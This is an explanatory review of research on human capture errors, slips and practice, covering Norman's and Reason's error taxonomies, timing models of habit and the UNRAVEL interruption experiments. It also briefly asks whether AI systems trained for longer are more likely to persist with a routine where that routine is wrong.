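# Skill, automaticity and capture errors: does more practice make people and trained AI systems more prone to run the wrong routine?

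## What slips and capture errors are, and what is claimed about experts

A capture error is a slip in which a familiar sequence of actions takes over from the one a person intended. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman gave the example of driving home from his university when he meant to go to the fish store. The two routes are nearly identical, and he knows the route home much better. If his intention to turn off is not active enough when he reaches the turn, he misses it and drives home, even though his plan was sound and he knew the way to the store.

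Researchers on human error have argued from cases like this that practice removes the errors that come from not knowing what to do, but leaves people open to slips because practised sequences run with little attention. Some go further and claim that practice makes such slips more likely. A similar question for AI is whether a system trained for longer, or on more lopsided experience, is more likely to persist with a routine in a setting where the routine is wrong. Neither question has a clear answer until we decide which errors to count and what to divide them by.

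### The kinds of error

Most of the vocabulary comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose book Human Error (1990) set out the classification in full. In a later chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts errors by asking how far the person got. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If they did go as planned and still failed to bring about what the person wanted, the fault probably lies in the plan, and the error is a mistake. A slip is an action that departs from a sound intention. A lapse is a failure of memory during execution, such as skipping a step. (Norman uses "slip" more widely, for skipped steps and forgotten intentions too. The narrower usage applies from here on.)

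Dividing errors into just slips and mistakes turned out to be too coarse. JoHo's *skill based rule based and knowledge based performances chapter 3*, a study guide to Reason's book A Life in Error, describes a case at the Oyster Creek nuclear plant. Operators there took the water level in the annulus, a ring-shaped space around the reactor core, for the level over the fuel. The two levels are usually the same, but this time they differed. An alarm sounded three minutes after the error, yet nobody discovered the error until half an hour had passed. It looks like a mistake because the operators were acting on a wrong picture of the plant, but it also looks like a slip because that picture was the familiar one.

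Reason dealt with such cases using a scheme from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer, that has three levels of performance. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of *A Life in Error*, quotes Reason's explanation of them. At the skill-based level, a person runs through habitual sequences with little conscious control and no sense that there is a problem to solve. The other two levels apply only once the person notices a problem. Performance is rule-based if the person has a ready-made solution to apply, and knowledge-based if they have none and must reason one out or use trial and error.

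Reason's Generic Error-Modelling System, which builds on these levels, describes how people move between them. Suppose a worker at a control panel has transferred liquid between two reactors hundreds of times. The worker operates the valves with hardly a thought, checking the dials now and then. One check shows pressure building up, so the worker leaves the routine and tries a stored rule that if pressure builds during a transfer, a valve on the line may be shut. But the valves are open. According to Reason's system, people at this stage first look for an analogy that would let them use another rule they know, and reason from first principles only when that fails. Here the piping diagram and the properties of the chemical point to a blockage, because the liquid has solidified in the cold. The worker then applies a rule again, switching on the pipe heating, and returns to the routine if that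 works.

Each level has its own kind of error, which Reason illustrates with medical examples. A physician who prescribes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. Both are failures of execution at the skill-based level. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems has made a rule-based mistake, an error in applying a rule. A junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment, and reasons wrongly without that rule, has made a knowledge-based mistake.

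The levels describe performance rather than people, so even an expert does not work only at the skill-based level. An experienced driver steers and changes gear at the skill-based level, deals with other road users by rules, and returns to the knowledge-based level when roadworks force an unexpected change of route. Experts and beginners differ in how much of their work they do at each level.

Automaticity means that a practised action runs fast and with little attention. Norman assumes that a skilled person needs to specify an action only at the highest level ("drive home"), and that the component actions then run largely on their own, except at critical choice points. This is mostly a benefit, since it lets a driver talk to a passenger while driving. Attention can even do harm. Reason remarks, for example, that it would be unwise to concentrate on your feet while running down stairs two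 at a time.

### How a capture happens

Automaticity leads to a capture error only when the familiar sequence and the intended one share some steps and then diverge. The step at which they diverge is the branch point. Course notes from Calvin University give an example from the text editor vi, where typing ":w" saves a file and ":wq" saves it and quits the program. Someone who nearly always does both will sometimes quit when they wanted only to save. The branch point comes just after the "w". Until then, the habit and the intention call for the same keystrokes, so the habit causes no error.

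Norman explains slips in terms of schemas, which are organised units of memory that can direct action. An intention activates a high-level schema, which activates lower-level schemas for the parts of the task. Each lower-level schema fires when it is active enough and the situation matches its conditions well enough, and higher activation can make up for a poorer match, or the reverse. To reach the fish store, the driver has to add a schema for the turn to the well-practised set for going home. If the added schema isn't active enough when the driver reaches the turn, the usual ones carry on because the road still matches their conditions. On this account, a capture error requires both a strong habit and a weak intention. We can rarely tell from a single incident which contributed more, and Norman thinks most slips have several causes.

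Reason calls the same thing a strong habit intrusion. He says these make up about 40 per cent of all absent-minded slips, and describes them as intact, well-organised sequences that belong to an activity other than the intended one. People judge that they have done this other activity recently and often, and it shares locations, movements and objects with what they meant to do. Situations that can lead to such an intrusion include a new goal that requires leaving an established routine, and a change in local conditions that requires modifying one. Reason gives a fatal example of the second kind. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. The driver told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

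Practised people also make slips that are not captures. Reason became interested in the subject after he was about to put tea in a teapot, the cat started howling, and he spooned in cat food instead. Making tea and feeding the cat were both habitual for him, but a step from one got into the other without either routine replacing the other. A count of all slips therefore includes some that have nothing to do with a branch point.

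### The claim about experts

The mildest form of the claim, that experts make errors too, is hard to dispute. NASA's *Human Error, Skilled Performance, and Safety* states that even the most skilled professionals sometimes make errors on familiar tasks, and attributes this to the nature of perception and thought. This leaves open whether experts are more or less fallible than other people.

Reason writes that "absent-mindedness is the penalty we pay for being skilled", which sounds like a stronger claim than the more exact version in JoHo's study guide. In that version, the more skilled a person is, the more likely their errors are to take a "strong-but-wrong" form, at the skill-based or the rule-based level. A strong-but-wrong error is a well-established action or rule that does not suit the occasion. The guide's claim concerns the form an error takes once a person has made one, so it could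 be true of a surgeon who errs once in ten years. It also covers rule-based mistakes like the one at Oyster Creek, so it is not strictly a claim about slips.

Reason's account of how often errors occur weighs against the alarming interpretation. A table in his 1990 book, reproduced in a blog summary also titled *Human Error* (2005), compares the three levels. According to the table, skill-based errors may be numerous but occur in a small proportion of the opportunities for error, while knowledge-based errors are few but occur in a high proportion. This makes sense if people carry out a great many routine actions for every novel problem they face, because they can then make many slips even if the risk on each action is very low.

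The table compares kinds of performance, not experts with novices. Applying it to experts takes a further premise. The Josie King Foundation's *Human Performance* says that with increasing expertise, performance moves from the knowledge-based level toward the skill-based one. Together, the table and this premise imply that slips come to make up most of a person's errors simply because more of the steps are routine. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one attempt in five fails at the knowledge-based level and one in a hundred at the skill-based level, for everybody. Someone who comes to do 99 steps out of every 100 by routine will make far fewer errors than when most steps needed working out. About five in six of the remaining errors will be slips, even though this person is no more likely than before to slip on a routine step.

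Reason (1995) argued in *Understanding adverse events* that different types of error have different mechanisms and need different methods of risk management. If experts mostly make slips because they have stopped making mistakes, further teaching will do them little good but no harm. But if practice strengthens the routine that captures them, more drilling on the usual procedure could make slips more likely when the procedure changes.

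### Three readings of the claim

"Experts are prone to slips" can therefore mean at least three things:

1. Share of errors: slips make up a larger fraction of experts' errors than of novices' errors.
2. Slip rate: experts slip more often per opportunity, counting every step as an opportunity to slip.
3. Capture rate: experts follow the familiar sequence more often when they reach a branch point and mean to leave it.

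An example with invented numbers shows how far these can differ. A novice and an expert each carry out 1,000 steps, of which the same 20 are branch points. For simplicity, the example leaves out rule-based mistakes and lapses.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 steps | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based mistakes | 40 | 2 |
| Slips | 10 | 8 |
| Captures among those slips | 2 | 8 |
| Share of errors that are slips | 20% | 80% |
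| Slip rate (slips per step) | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Capture rate (captures per branch point) | 10% | 40% |

The expert makes 10 errors to the novice's 50, and slips a little less often overall. But at branch points, the steps where the routine is wrong, the expert goes wrong four times as often. The overall slip rate doesn't show this because it includes the other 980 of the 1,000 steps, where the novice slips eight times and the expert never does.

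The slip and capture rates can also fall. If the expert makes 2 mistakes and 3 slips, only one of them a capture error, the share of errors that are slips still triples, to 60%, but the slip rate drops to 0.3% and the capture rate to 5%. This expert has improved on every measure that matters for safety. A rising share of slips is therefore very weak evidence that practice does harm, since we would expect the same rise if practice worked as intended.

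Which person is safer can also depend on how often branch points turn up. Suppose a new procedure raises their number from 20 to 200 in every 1,000 steps, and that the capture rates in the table stay where they are. The expert now makes 80 captures and 2 mistakes. The novice makes 20 captures, the same 40 mistakes and six or seven other slips, for a total of about 67. The expert, who had a fifth of the novice's errors under the old procedure, now has more. (In practice an expert who met a branch point at every fifth step would presumably start paying attention, so the capture rate would not stay at 40%. The point is only that an error rate measured in ordinary conditions may be a poor guide to altered ones.)

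Almost by definition, the capture rate rises between no practice and some practice, because a driver who has never taken the road home cannot follow it out of habit. It is an open question what happens as a competent person becomes highly practised. The capture rate might keep rising, level off, or fall as the person gets better at noticing when to depart from the routine.

The collections of everyday slips cannot settle this, because people don't record the occasions when things went right. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and Reason's 40 per cent is also a proportion of slips. Such collections are good evidence that captures happen and of what they look like.

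Which reading the evidence in the following sections bears on depends on what the researchers counted. They can compare the share of errors that each type makes up if they have a list of errors from people with different levels of experience. They also need the number of steps to calculate a slip rate, and the number of branch points to calculate a capture rate. Branch points are easiest to count when an experimenter has built them into the task.

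## Theories of why practice should raise or lower the risk

A driver who means to stop at the fish store gets home without any fish only if three things go wrong. He fails to attend to the turn when he reaches it, the familiar route wins out over his intention, and he doesn't notice in time to go back. The chance of an uncorrected capture error at a branch point is therefore the product of three factors:

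*chance of no check at the branch point × chance that the routine wins without a check × chance that the slip goes uncorrected*

Attention to the choice counts as a check only if it comes early enough and is strong enough to stop the routine. The capture rate is the product of the first two factors, and the third determines how many captures do lasting harm.

Practice could push these factors in different directions. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a newly competent worker makes no check at 20% of branch points, the routine takes over in half of those cases, and half of the resulting slips go uncorrected. The capture rate is then 10%, and uncorrected slips occur at 5% of branch points. Years later, the same worker makes no check at 40% of branch points and the routine takes over in 80% of those cases, but only 15% of the slips go uncorrected. The capture rate has more than tripled,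 to 32%, but uncorrected slips occur at 4.8% of branch points, so someone who looked only at finished work would see almost no change.

### Missed checks

Reason holds that people carrying out a practised sequence check on it now and then. According to Chris Johnson's lecture notes on Reason's error-modelling system, they check whether the actions are going to plan and whether the plan will still achieve its outcome. If they don't check just before a branch point, habit determines which branch they follow. According to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, people can miss this check because an interruption or distraction takes up their limited attention at a critical point. Reason's categories, as listed in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, include "reduced intentionality", where a person does the wrong thing or forgets what to do, often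 after a delay.

The timing of checks matters as well as their number, so checking more often doesn't always prevent errors. The same list has a category for over-attention, in which a mistimed check leads someone to skip or repeat a step.

In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) propose a mechanism for this with two levels of control. At the lower level, called contention scheduling, the schemas of Norman's account inhibit one another until one passes its threshold and takes over. Above it, a supervisory attentional mechanism monitors the process and can raise or lower the activation of particular schemas, but cannot select one directly. Routine actions need only the lower level, and capture errors occur when that level selects a schema without supervision. As evidence for two levels, Norman and Shallice cite patients with frontal lobe damage. In a card-sorting test, these patients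 tend to keep sorting by the old rule after it has changed, even when the examiner tells them they are wrong.

In this theory, practice reduces the need for supervision. A beginner's schemas are small and fit the situation poorly, so the beginner has to use attention to force or delay one step after another. With practice, schemas come to cover longer stretches of behaviour and fit the situation better, so each can stay in control for longer. Suppose a beginner attends to every second step and an expert to every tenth. If those checks fell at random relative to the branch points, the beginner would miss half of the branch points and the expert 90%.

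But the checks need not fall at random. Norman and Shallice list five kinds of task that call for deliberate control:

- planning or making decisions
- troubleshooting
- doing something novel or poorly learned
- doing something dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or a temptation

A branch point is an example of the last of these. An expert who saves attention for such moments could check far less often than a beginner and still miss fewer branch points. The theory does not explain how a person recognises in time that a habit needs overriding, and the two camps disagree mostly about this.

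Practice also frees attention. Norman and Shallice argue that a well-learned task interferes less with other tasks. The person can use the spare attention to monitor the work or for something else, but Reason writes that in very familiar tasks our conscious minds are nearly always on something other than the job in hand.

### Why the familiar routine wins

If the person doesn't check, the outcome depends on which schema is stronger. Norman and Shallice suggest that a schema's threshold may fall with use, which would make a practised routine easier to set off. They also argue that a strong enough trigger can override deliberate attention. Their example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and the word "red" in green ink interferes with answering "green". They liken these intrusions to capture errors. If practice strengthens the trigger, an expert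 may need a more forceful check than a beginner to stop the same routine.

In 1988 the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed a different explanation of automaticity. According to his instance theory, memory stores a separate episode each time a person responds to something. When the same thing turns up again, the stored episodes race against each other and against the slower process of working out the answer, and the first to finish supplies the response. A beginner has few episodes and must mostly work out the answer, whereas a practised person has so many that one of them nearly always comes to mind first.

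This explains why practice makes responses faster, and why the gains shrink. The response time is the shortest of all the retrieval times. If those times are independent draws from one distribution, the shortest tends to be lower when there are more of them. With one distribution that suits the theory (a Weibull distribution with shape parameter 2), four times as many episodes would halve the average response time. If 100 episodes gave an average of 0.8 seconds, 400 would give 0.4 seconds and 1,600 would give 0.2.

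A simple extension shows what might happen at a branch point. Let the driver have 900 stored episodes of going straight on and 100 of turning off, all racing on equal terms. Each episode is equally likely to come first, so the chance of going straight on is 90%. If he then drives home another 9,000 times and never turns off, the chance rises to 99%. But if the next 9,000 trips keep the old proportions, the chance stays at 90% however practised he becomes. On this calculation, more practice makes the routine more likely to win only if the practice is lopsided. (This leaves out the driver's intention, which should presumably help him to retrieve the episodes that match it. It also treats an episode from ten years ago as equal to yesterday's.)

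Research on habits offers a third reason to expect people to run the familiar routine when it is wrong. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, describe a professor who walks to the entrance he has used for years although he knows it is closed for renovations. In their view, the familiar surroundings bring the response to mind directly, without any goal behind it. Habit memory activates specific responses quickly but resists change, so the professor's habit will take far longer to change than he took to learn of the closure. Other psychologists think a leftover goal of using the old entrance drives him there. Wood and colleagues object that this explanation cannot be refuted, because a defender can always suppose some further goal. They accept that people can override a habit, given enough motivation and opportunity.

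### The response-preparation model

*Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick et al., 2019) presents a mathematical model of how an old response competes with a new one. The model was built for an experiment in which people practised pressing a particular key for each of four symbols, then had to learn a swap of two of the keys. Its central idea is that a familiar cue makes a person prepare the habitual response, but a better response can replace it before the person acts.

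The model works as follows. After a symbol appears, the old response becomes ready at some moment that varies from trial to trial. The new response also becomes ready at a varying moment, on average later. Only one response can be in preparation at a time, and the new one replaces the old as soon as it is ready. Whenever the person acts, they produce whichever response they have prepared by then. So a person who acts at time *t* gives the old response if it is ready by *t* and the new one isn't. Hardwick and colleagues assume that the two times are independent and normally distributed, which makes the chance of the old response the product of two terms:

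P(old response at *t*) = Φ((*t* − μ_old)/σ_old) × [1 − Φ((*t* − μ_new)/σ_new)]

Here μ is the average time at which a response becomes ready, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations.

Suppose a well-practised old response is ready at 0.35 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a new response is ready at 0.50 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates from the experiment. At 0.40 seconds, the old response is one standard deviation past its average, so it has an 84% chance of being ready. The new one is one standard deviation short of its average, so it has an 84% chance of not being ready. Multiplying the two gives a 71% chance that the person gives the old response. At 0.70 seconds, the old response is practically certain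 to be ready, but the new one is ready 98% of the time, so the person gives the old response on only 2% of trials.

Now suppose the person had practised the old response less, so that it is ready at 0.45 seconds instead of 0.35, with everything else the same.

| Time of response | Chance of the old response, well practised (0.35 s) | Chance of the old response, less practised (0.45 s) |
|---|---|---|
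| 0.30 s | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.40 s | 71% | 13% |
| 0.50 s | 50% | 42% |
| 0.60 s | 16% | 16% |
| 0.70 s | 2% | 2% |

Extra practice makes a large difference at 0.40 seconds and almost none from 0.60 seconds on. The practised response is ready sooner but is no harder to override, so there is a longer gap before the new response can replace it. If this is right, experiments that let people take their time will find little effect of practice, even if the same people would make many capture errors when rushed.

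The full model also accounts for guessing. When neither response is ready, the person guesses among the four keys and hits the old one a quarter of the time. With these guesses included, the figures at 0.40 seconds are 74% for the well-practised response and 31% for the less practised one. An experimenter has to subtract the lucky guesses before counting capture errors.

The other part is a lapse term, for trials on which the new response is available but fails to replace the old one. If the new response, once available, replaces the old one with probability ρ, then the chance of giving the old response, ignoring guesses, is the chance that the old one is ready × (1 − ρ × the chance that the new one is ready). With ρ at 95%, the practised person gives the old response 7% of the time at 0.70 seconds, and never less than 5% of the time however long they wait. Hardwick and colleagues had reason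 to include the term, since people with four days of practice still made some of these errors when they had about a second to prepare.

The lapse term matters more outside the laboratory. The main part of the model describes someone who is attending to the task, knows that it has changed and has to act quickly. Norman's driver has several minutes to prepare for the turn but spends them thinking about something else, which the model represents as a low ρ. The model does not specify whether practice lowers ρ, which is the same question as the earlier one about missed checks.

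Practice could also change *when* people choose to act. Someone used to answering fast may keep doing so after the task changes, and Hardwick and colleagues suspect that their most practised participants did this even with no time limit. In the example, a person who moves from responding at 0.70 seconds to responding at 0.50 goes from 2% old responses to 50%, with no change in the habit. Slowing down would then reduce the errors. Anything that makes the new response ready sooner should also help. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (2021) used a model of this kind and found that reward did so. If the new response were ready at 0.45 seconds instead of 0.50, the share of old responses at 0.40 seconds would fall from 71% to 58%.

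An older and simpler theory holds that practice makes habits stronger, not just faster. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes and then criticises an influential version, in which repetition strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response while the person's knowledge of outcomes loses influence, until the link takes over. A strength theory predicts that more practice will make the routine harder to override even when people have plenty of time. Hardwick and colleagues considered a version of their own model in which a habit could have intermediate strength, with the old response prepared on only some trials. They found it hard to distinguish from the all-or-nothing version and did not need it to explain their results. That is a reason to prefer the all-or-nothing version, which is simpler, but it is not much evidence against intermediate strength.

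An abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* reports that the timing model can account for errors in laboratory tasks where a distracting feature of the display suggests the wrong response, as well as errors with swapped keys. But it may not cover every kind of capture. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared tests in which people must switch to a different response with tests in which they must withhold a response they no longer have reason to make, and concluded that preparation time affects the two differently. Turning off for the fish store is a switch, while typing ":w" in vi without the habitual "q" is closer to withholding.

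### Catching the slip

Slips are easier to notice than mistakes. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's explanation that it isn't always obvious what the ideal plan would have been, so a mistake can go unnoticed for long periods. In contrast, a driver who arrives home without the fish he meant to buy knows what he should have done.

Practice should help people catch a capture error, because an experienced person knows what the result should look like and has spare attention to check it. But practised action can also be harder to correct quickly. In Norman and Shallice's theory, a schema that has taken control keeps running until it reaches its goal, lacks something it needs, or is actively switched off. Practised schemas also cover longer stretches of behaviour, so an expert may carry out more of the wrong routine before reaching a natural stopping point.

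Speed also makes a habit harder to interrupt. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* compares taking back control of a running habit to a stop-signal task, in which people must respond quickly to one signal but hold back if a second follows. They usually manage to hold back only if the second signal comes soon after the first. Similarly, a person can interrupt a habit only if they work out quickly enough that the next action is wrong, and a faster sequence gives them less time. People may also remember the steps they complete without attention less well, which would make an error harder to spot afterwards.

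Whether a late correction helps depends on the task. A driver who takes the usual route by mistake can turn the car round, but a nurse who injects the usual drug by mistake may be unable to undo it, even after noticing the slip within a second.

### The case that experts keep control

In the theories so far, practice mostly reduces the attention people give to their actions. Some philosophers and psychologists think this misdescribes expertise and would expect experts to make more of the important checks.

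Their usual opponent is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued with his brother Stuart that people start by following rules and end by responding intuitively, so that in normal conditions experts "do what normally works". At the other extreme, intellectualists such as the philosopher Jason Stanley hold that acting skilfully means using knowledge that one could state as propositions, even if only as "this is the way to do it".

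In *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, Bermúdez sets out the evidence for Dreyfus's view. Expert golfers needed twice as many attempts to sink a putt right after describing their technique. Athletes often cannot say why they made a move. Expert cricket batters believe they watch the ball throughout, but eye-tracking shows that they look away early, towards where they expect it to bounce. These findings suggest that explicit thought does not help skilled performance, and may harm it.

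Bermúdez replies that these findings may show that thinking about the mechanics of a putt ruins it, but not that thinking about where the ball should go does any harm. In his attention-control account, an intention must structure a skilled person's attention throughout the performance. The intention can be any representation of the goal, including a sentence, a picture or a feel for a movement. He counts keeping it active as a form of reflection because doing so takes effort and uses working memory. In this account, practice can automate the parts of the performance but not the work of coordinating them.

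Bermúdez applies this to everyday habitual action as well as to sport, which brings him close to Norman's explanation of the fish-store slip. Both make the outcome depend on keeping an intention active, but they would classify the failure differently. Norman would see the slip as a product of well-organised skill when an intention fades, while Bermúdez would say that a person whose intention has faded has stopped acting skilfully, so the slip is a lack of skill. The attention-control account explains what skilled action requires, but not how often people with ten years' practice meet that requirement.

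Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain propose a more testable theory, called meshed control. As skill develops, automatic processes take over the details of execution and the person's thinking shifts to strategy. This thinking plays a larger part as conditions become more difficult. Pacherie and Mylopoulos (2021), in *Beyond automaticity*, take a similar view and illustrate it with the tennis player Rafael Nadal. He may decide to play aggressively from the back of the court, then find that his opponent defends the baseline better than he expected. A skilled player notices this and changes the plan, for instance by forcing the opponent towards the net, while a beginner still struggling to hit the ball has no attention left to notice. If branch points at work are like this, the freed attention goes to the points where a capture would otherwise happen, and practice lowers the first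 factor.

Two other writers argue that top performers resist automaticity on purpose. The philosopher Barbara Montero holds that experts at their best often think about, plan and monitor what they are doing, and that this doesn't generally make them perform worse. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that most people let an everyday skill become automatic once it is good enough, and then stop improving. On his account, future experts avoid this by setting themselves harder goals that keep their performance under conscious control.

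Ericsson's account separates experience from expertise. It predicts that, in a new setting, a worker who has only repeated the usual procedure will fall back on it, while one who has kept practising harder variations will notice that it no longer fits. Meshed control predicts that skilled people in general will adapt better than beginners, because they have attention to spare for the change. The theories of habit predict that the most practised people will follow the old routine most often. The timing model predicts this mainly when people are in a hurry, while a strength theory predicts it even when they have plenty of time.

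## Experiments on practice and losing one's place after an interruption

The most direct experimental evidence that practice can increase errors comes from tasks interrupted partway through a series of steps. When people return to the task, they sometimes repeat a step or skip one. Erik Altmann and Zach Hambrick, psychologists at Michigan State University, found that these sequence errors became more common with practice, although people got faster and on most measures more accurate. These errors have a different cause from Norman's missed turn for the fish store.

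### The UNRAVEL task

Errors in routine tasks are hard to study because people make few of them. In one earlier experiment on interruptions, participants had to make 50 cups of coffee before the researchers had enough errors to analyse. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) used a task that produces errors faster.

Participants see a letter and a digit on a screen. One character is red or yellow, one is underlined or in italics, and one sits above or below a box. Each letter of the word UNRAVEL stands for a question about the display. For U, participants decide whether the marked character is underlined or in italics; for N, whether the letter is near to or far from the start of the alphabet; and for R, whether the coloured character is red or yellow. They answer one question per display, in the order of the word, and go back to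 U after L. Participants could answer any of the questions about any display, so nothing on the screen shows which question comes next.

Each answer has its own key, such as "r" for red and "y" for yellow, so the key a person presses shows which step they thought they were on. Answering the wrong question is a sequence error, while choosing the right question but getting the answer wrong is a nonsequence error. Anyone who can spell the word knows the order of the steps, so sequence errors do not come from ignorance of the procedure.

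About every six steps, a box replaced the display, and the participant had to type characters into it before resuming. The 200 students in the first experiment typed four characters each time, and the 100 in the second typed two. Each student had 40 interruptions in a session of about half an hour.

| | Four characters | Two characters |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of interruption | 4.4 s | 2.8 s |
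| Sequence errors on the first step after an interruption | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Sequence errors on the next four steps | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The longer interruptions tripled the rate of sequence errors and the shorter ones doubled it, but only on the first step after the interruption. Nonsequence errors did not change, so the interruptions made people lose their place rather than making them generally careless.

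People also slowed down little after an interruption. They took about 0.3 seconds longer than usual on the next step after a four-character interruption, and no longer than usual after a two-character one. A person who resumes in the wrong place may therefore not hesitate enough to prompt a check.

The shorter interruptions took no longer than an ordinary step of the task, so memories fading with time cannot be the whole explanation. Altmann and colleagues suggest that, in uninterrupted work, having one step in mind activates the next. An interruption moves attention elsewhere and stops this activation, so the person must rely more on memory to work out where they were.

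Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, describe an influential model called memory for goals, in which each goal's activation in memory fades with time and the most active goal controls what the person does. If the wrong goal is more active than the right one, the person acts on the wrong one.

Their own experiments tested whether people suppress the step they were on when an interruption arrives. If so, returning to the same kind of judgement afterwards should be harder than moving to a different one. Participants found it easier, which suggests that the last step before the interruption stays active. This fits the idea that people resume from a memory of that step, although they could be ready to make a judgement again without remembering that they had made it.

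The pattern of errors in UNRAVEL also suggests that people's memory of their position is uncertain. Most sequence errors put people one step from the right place. After the four-character interruptions, people repeated the last step more often than they skipped one, while in uninterrupted work skipping was more common. Altmann and colleagues suspect that people skip a step because activation has run too far ahead, and repeat one because their memory of having done it has faded.

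### What a second session did

Altmann and Hambrick tested the effect of practice in *Practice increases procedural errors after task interruption* (2017). According to Medical Xpress' *Skilled workers more prone to mistakes when interrupted* (2017), 224 people performed a computer-based procedure in two sessions on separate days. A simple typing task interrupted them at random, and they then had to remember their last step to choose the next. In the second session, they worked faster and were more accurate on most measures, but they resumed at the wrong step more often after interruptions.

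The proposed mechanism works as follows:

1. Each step leaves a memory of having been done.
2. After an interruption, the person tries to recall the most recent step and does the one that follows it.
3. Practice makes each step quicker, so the memories lie closer together in time and are easier to confuse.
4. The person more often takes an earlier step for the latest one, and so repeats work already done, or misjudges their place in the other direction and skips a step.

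As an invented example, suppose an interruption lasts 4 seconds and each step takes 3. When the person returns, they finished the last step 4 seconds ago and the one before it 7 seconds ago, so the memory of the earlier step is 75% older. If practice cuts the step time to 1.5 seconds, the memories are 4 and 5.5 seconds old, and the earlier one is 38% older. Keeping 3-second steps but doubling the interruption to 8 seconds gives the same 38%, because the memories are then 8 and 11 seconds old. If the ratio of the ages determines how easily people confuse two memories, halving the time per step does as much harm as doubling the interruption.

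The mechanism also explains why practice can make people better at a task but worse at resuming it after an interruption. When they work uninterrupted, each step activates the next, so they have less need to tell old memories apart.

Medical Xpress reports the direction of the change but no error rates, and the size of the change matters for anyone deciding whether practice is worthwhile. Suppose practice lowers sequence errors on ordinary steps from 2% to 1.5% and raises them on the first step after an interruption from 6% to 7%. The practised person then makes fewer sequence errors overall unless more than a third of all steps follow an interruption. But if the rate after interruptions rises to 10%, practice does net harm as soon as more than one step in nine follows an interruption. (In the 2014 experiments the proportion was about one in six.)

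Besides working faster, people in the second session have done every step many more times, so they have more old memories of each step that could interfere with the latest one. An experiment could separate the two explanations by making practised people work at their earlier pace. If the extra errors disappeared, that would support the explanation based on speed, but if they remained, the build-up of old memories would be a better candidate.

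### Why this is not a capture error

In a capture error, a more familiar sequence takes over from the intended one, but UNRAVEL has only one sequence, the one participants intend to follow. They make errors because they are mistaken about which step they have reached. In this report's terms, most of these errors are lapses, so they fall outside all three readings of the claim about experts.

Norman's driver, by contrast, knows where he is but follows the wrong route. Knowing that route better may make his error more likely. If UNRAVEL participants knew which step they had just done, knowing the order better would, if anything, make them more likely to do the right step next.

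The most common errors after a break were off by one step, as we'd expect from people who remember roughly where they were. If people often went back to the routine's usual starting point out of habit, the errors should include many jumps back to U from the later steps.

The two kinds of error also need different remedies. A record of completed steps would solve the problem of losing one's place in UNRAVEL, however strong the routine. It would do little to help the driver, who needs a reminder of the fish store just before the turn.

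### Practice with interruptions

Other experiments seem to show that practice helps. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance in interrupted and uninterrupted multistep task* (Radović, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure with five steps. The participants, 89 of whom remained in the analysis, each worked through the procedure 96 times in the main part of the experiment. They were randomly assigned to four groups that differed in how often they had to stop and sort ten letters into vowels and consonants. The least interrupted group had 24 interruptions in total, and the most interrupted had 214.

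The least interrupted group made a sequence error on 13.7% of its returns to the task, and the most interrupted group on 4%. That group had about nine times as many interruptions to learn from, so Radović and colleagues also compared the groups on their first 23 interruptions alone. The difference was nearly as large, at 14.2% and 4.9%. They conclude that the most interrupted group did better because it expected interruptions and prepared for them, perhaps by memorizing each completed step more carefully.

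This preparation seems to have slowed people down in uninterrupted runs, where the most interrupted group took 1.46 seconds per step and the least interrupted group took 1.05. Practice appeared to speed up resumption, because the groups returned to the task equally fast when the comparison covered only the first 23 interruptions.

Radović and colleagues describe resumption as a trainable skill, but their evidence that practice makes it more *accurate* is weak. The most interrupted group's error rate was 4.9% over the first 23 interruptions and 4% over all 214, which implies about 3.9% for the later ones. That drop of about one percentage point is within the standard error of the first figure, which is 1.1 points.

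When the groups are compared on their first 23 interruptions, they also differ in how much they had practiced the procedure. The most interrupted group had three interruptions in each of three-quarters of its runs, so it reached its twenty-third after about ten runs. The least interrupted group needed nearly all 96. The least interrupted group therefore had more practice on the steps, and it made more errors when returning to them after an interruption. This effect is in the same direction as the one Altmann and Hambrick found.

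The difference in pace supports the same conclusion. The most interrupted group worked more slowly, and on Altmann and Hambrick's account this alone should have made its memories easier to tell apart. But one of the two groups with 72 interruptions was the fastest of the four in uninterrupted runs, at 0.97 seconds per step. The published averages imply that it made errors on about 8.5% of its returns, a lower rate than the slower group with 24 interruptions. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that expectation matters as well as pace.

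There is better evidence that practice improves accuracy in a narrower case, when people repeatedly return from an interruption at the same step. Zish, McCurry and Trafton (2020), in *The benefits of practice with interruptions is step-specific*, ran two studies of this with the kind of computer system that doctors use to enter orders for patients. Participants' error rate fell with practice. The results suggested that the benefit was limited to the particular combination of task, interruption and step they had practised, and did not come from a general skill of resuming that would also help at other steps. Zish and colleagues attribute the benefit to an association between the three, so that finishing a familiar interruption brings the right step to mind.

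The order-entry result helps to explain why participants in the 2017 experiment got worse even though they, too, had practised with interruptions. They had spent the whole first session stopping and resuming, but the interruptions came at random, so they had less opportunity to associate an interruption with one particular step. Expecting interruptions would not obviously have helped either, since they already knew from the first session that interruptions would come.

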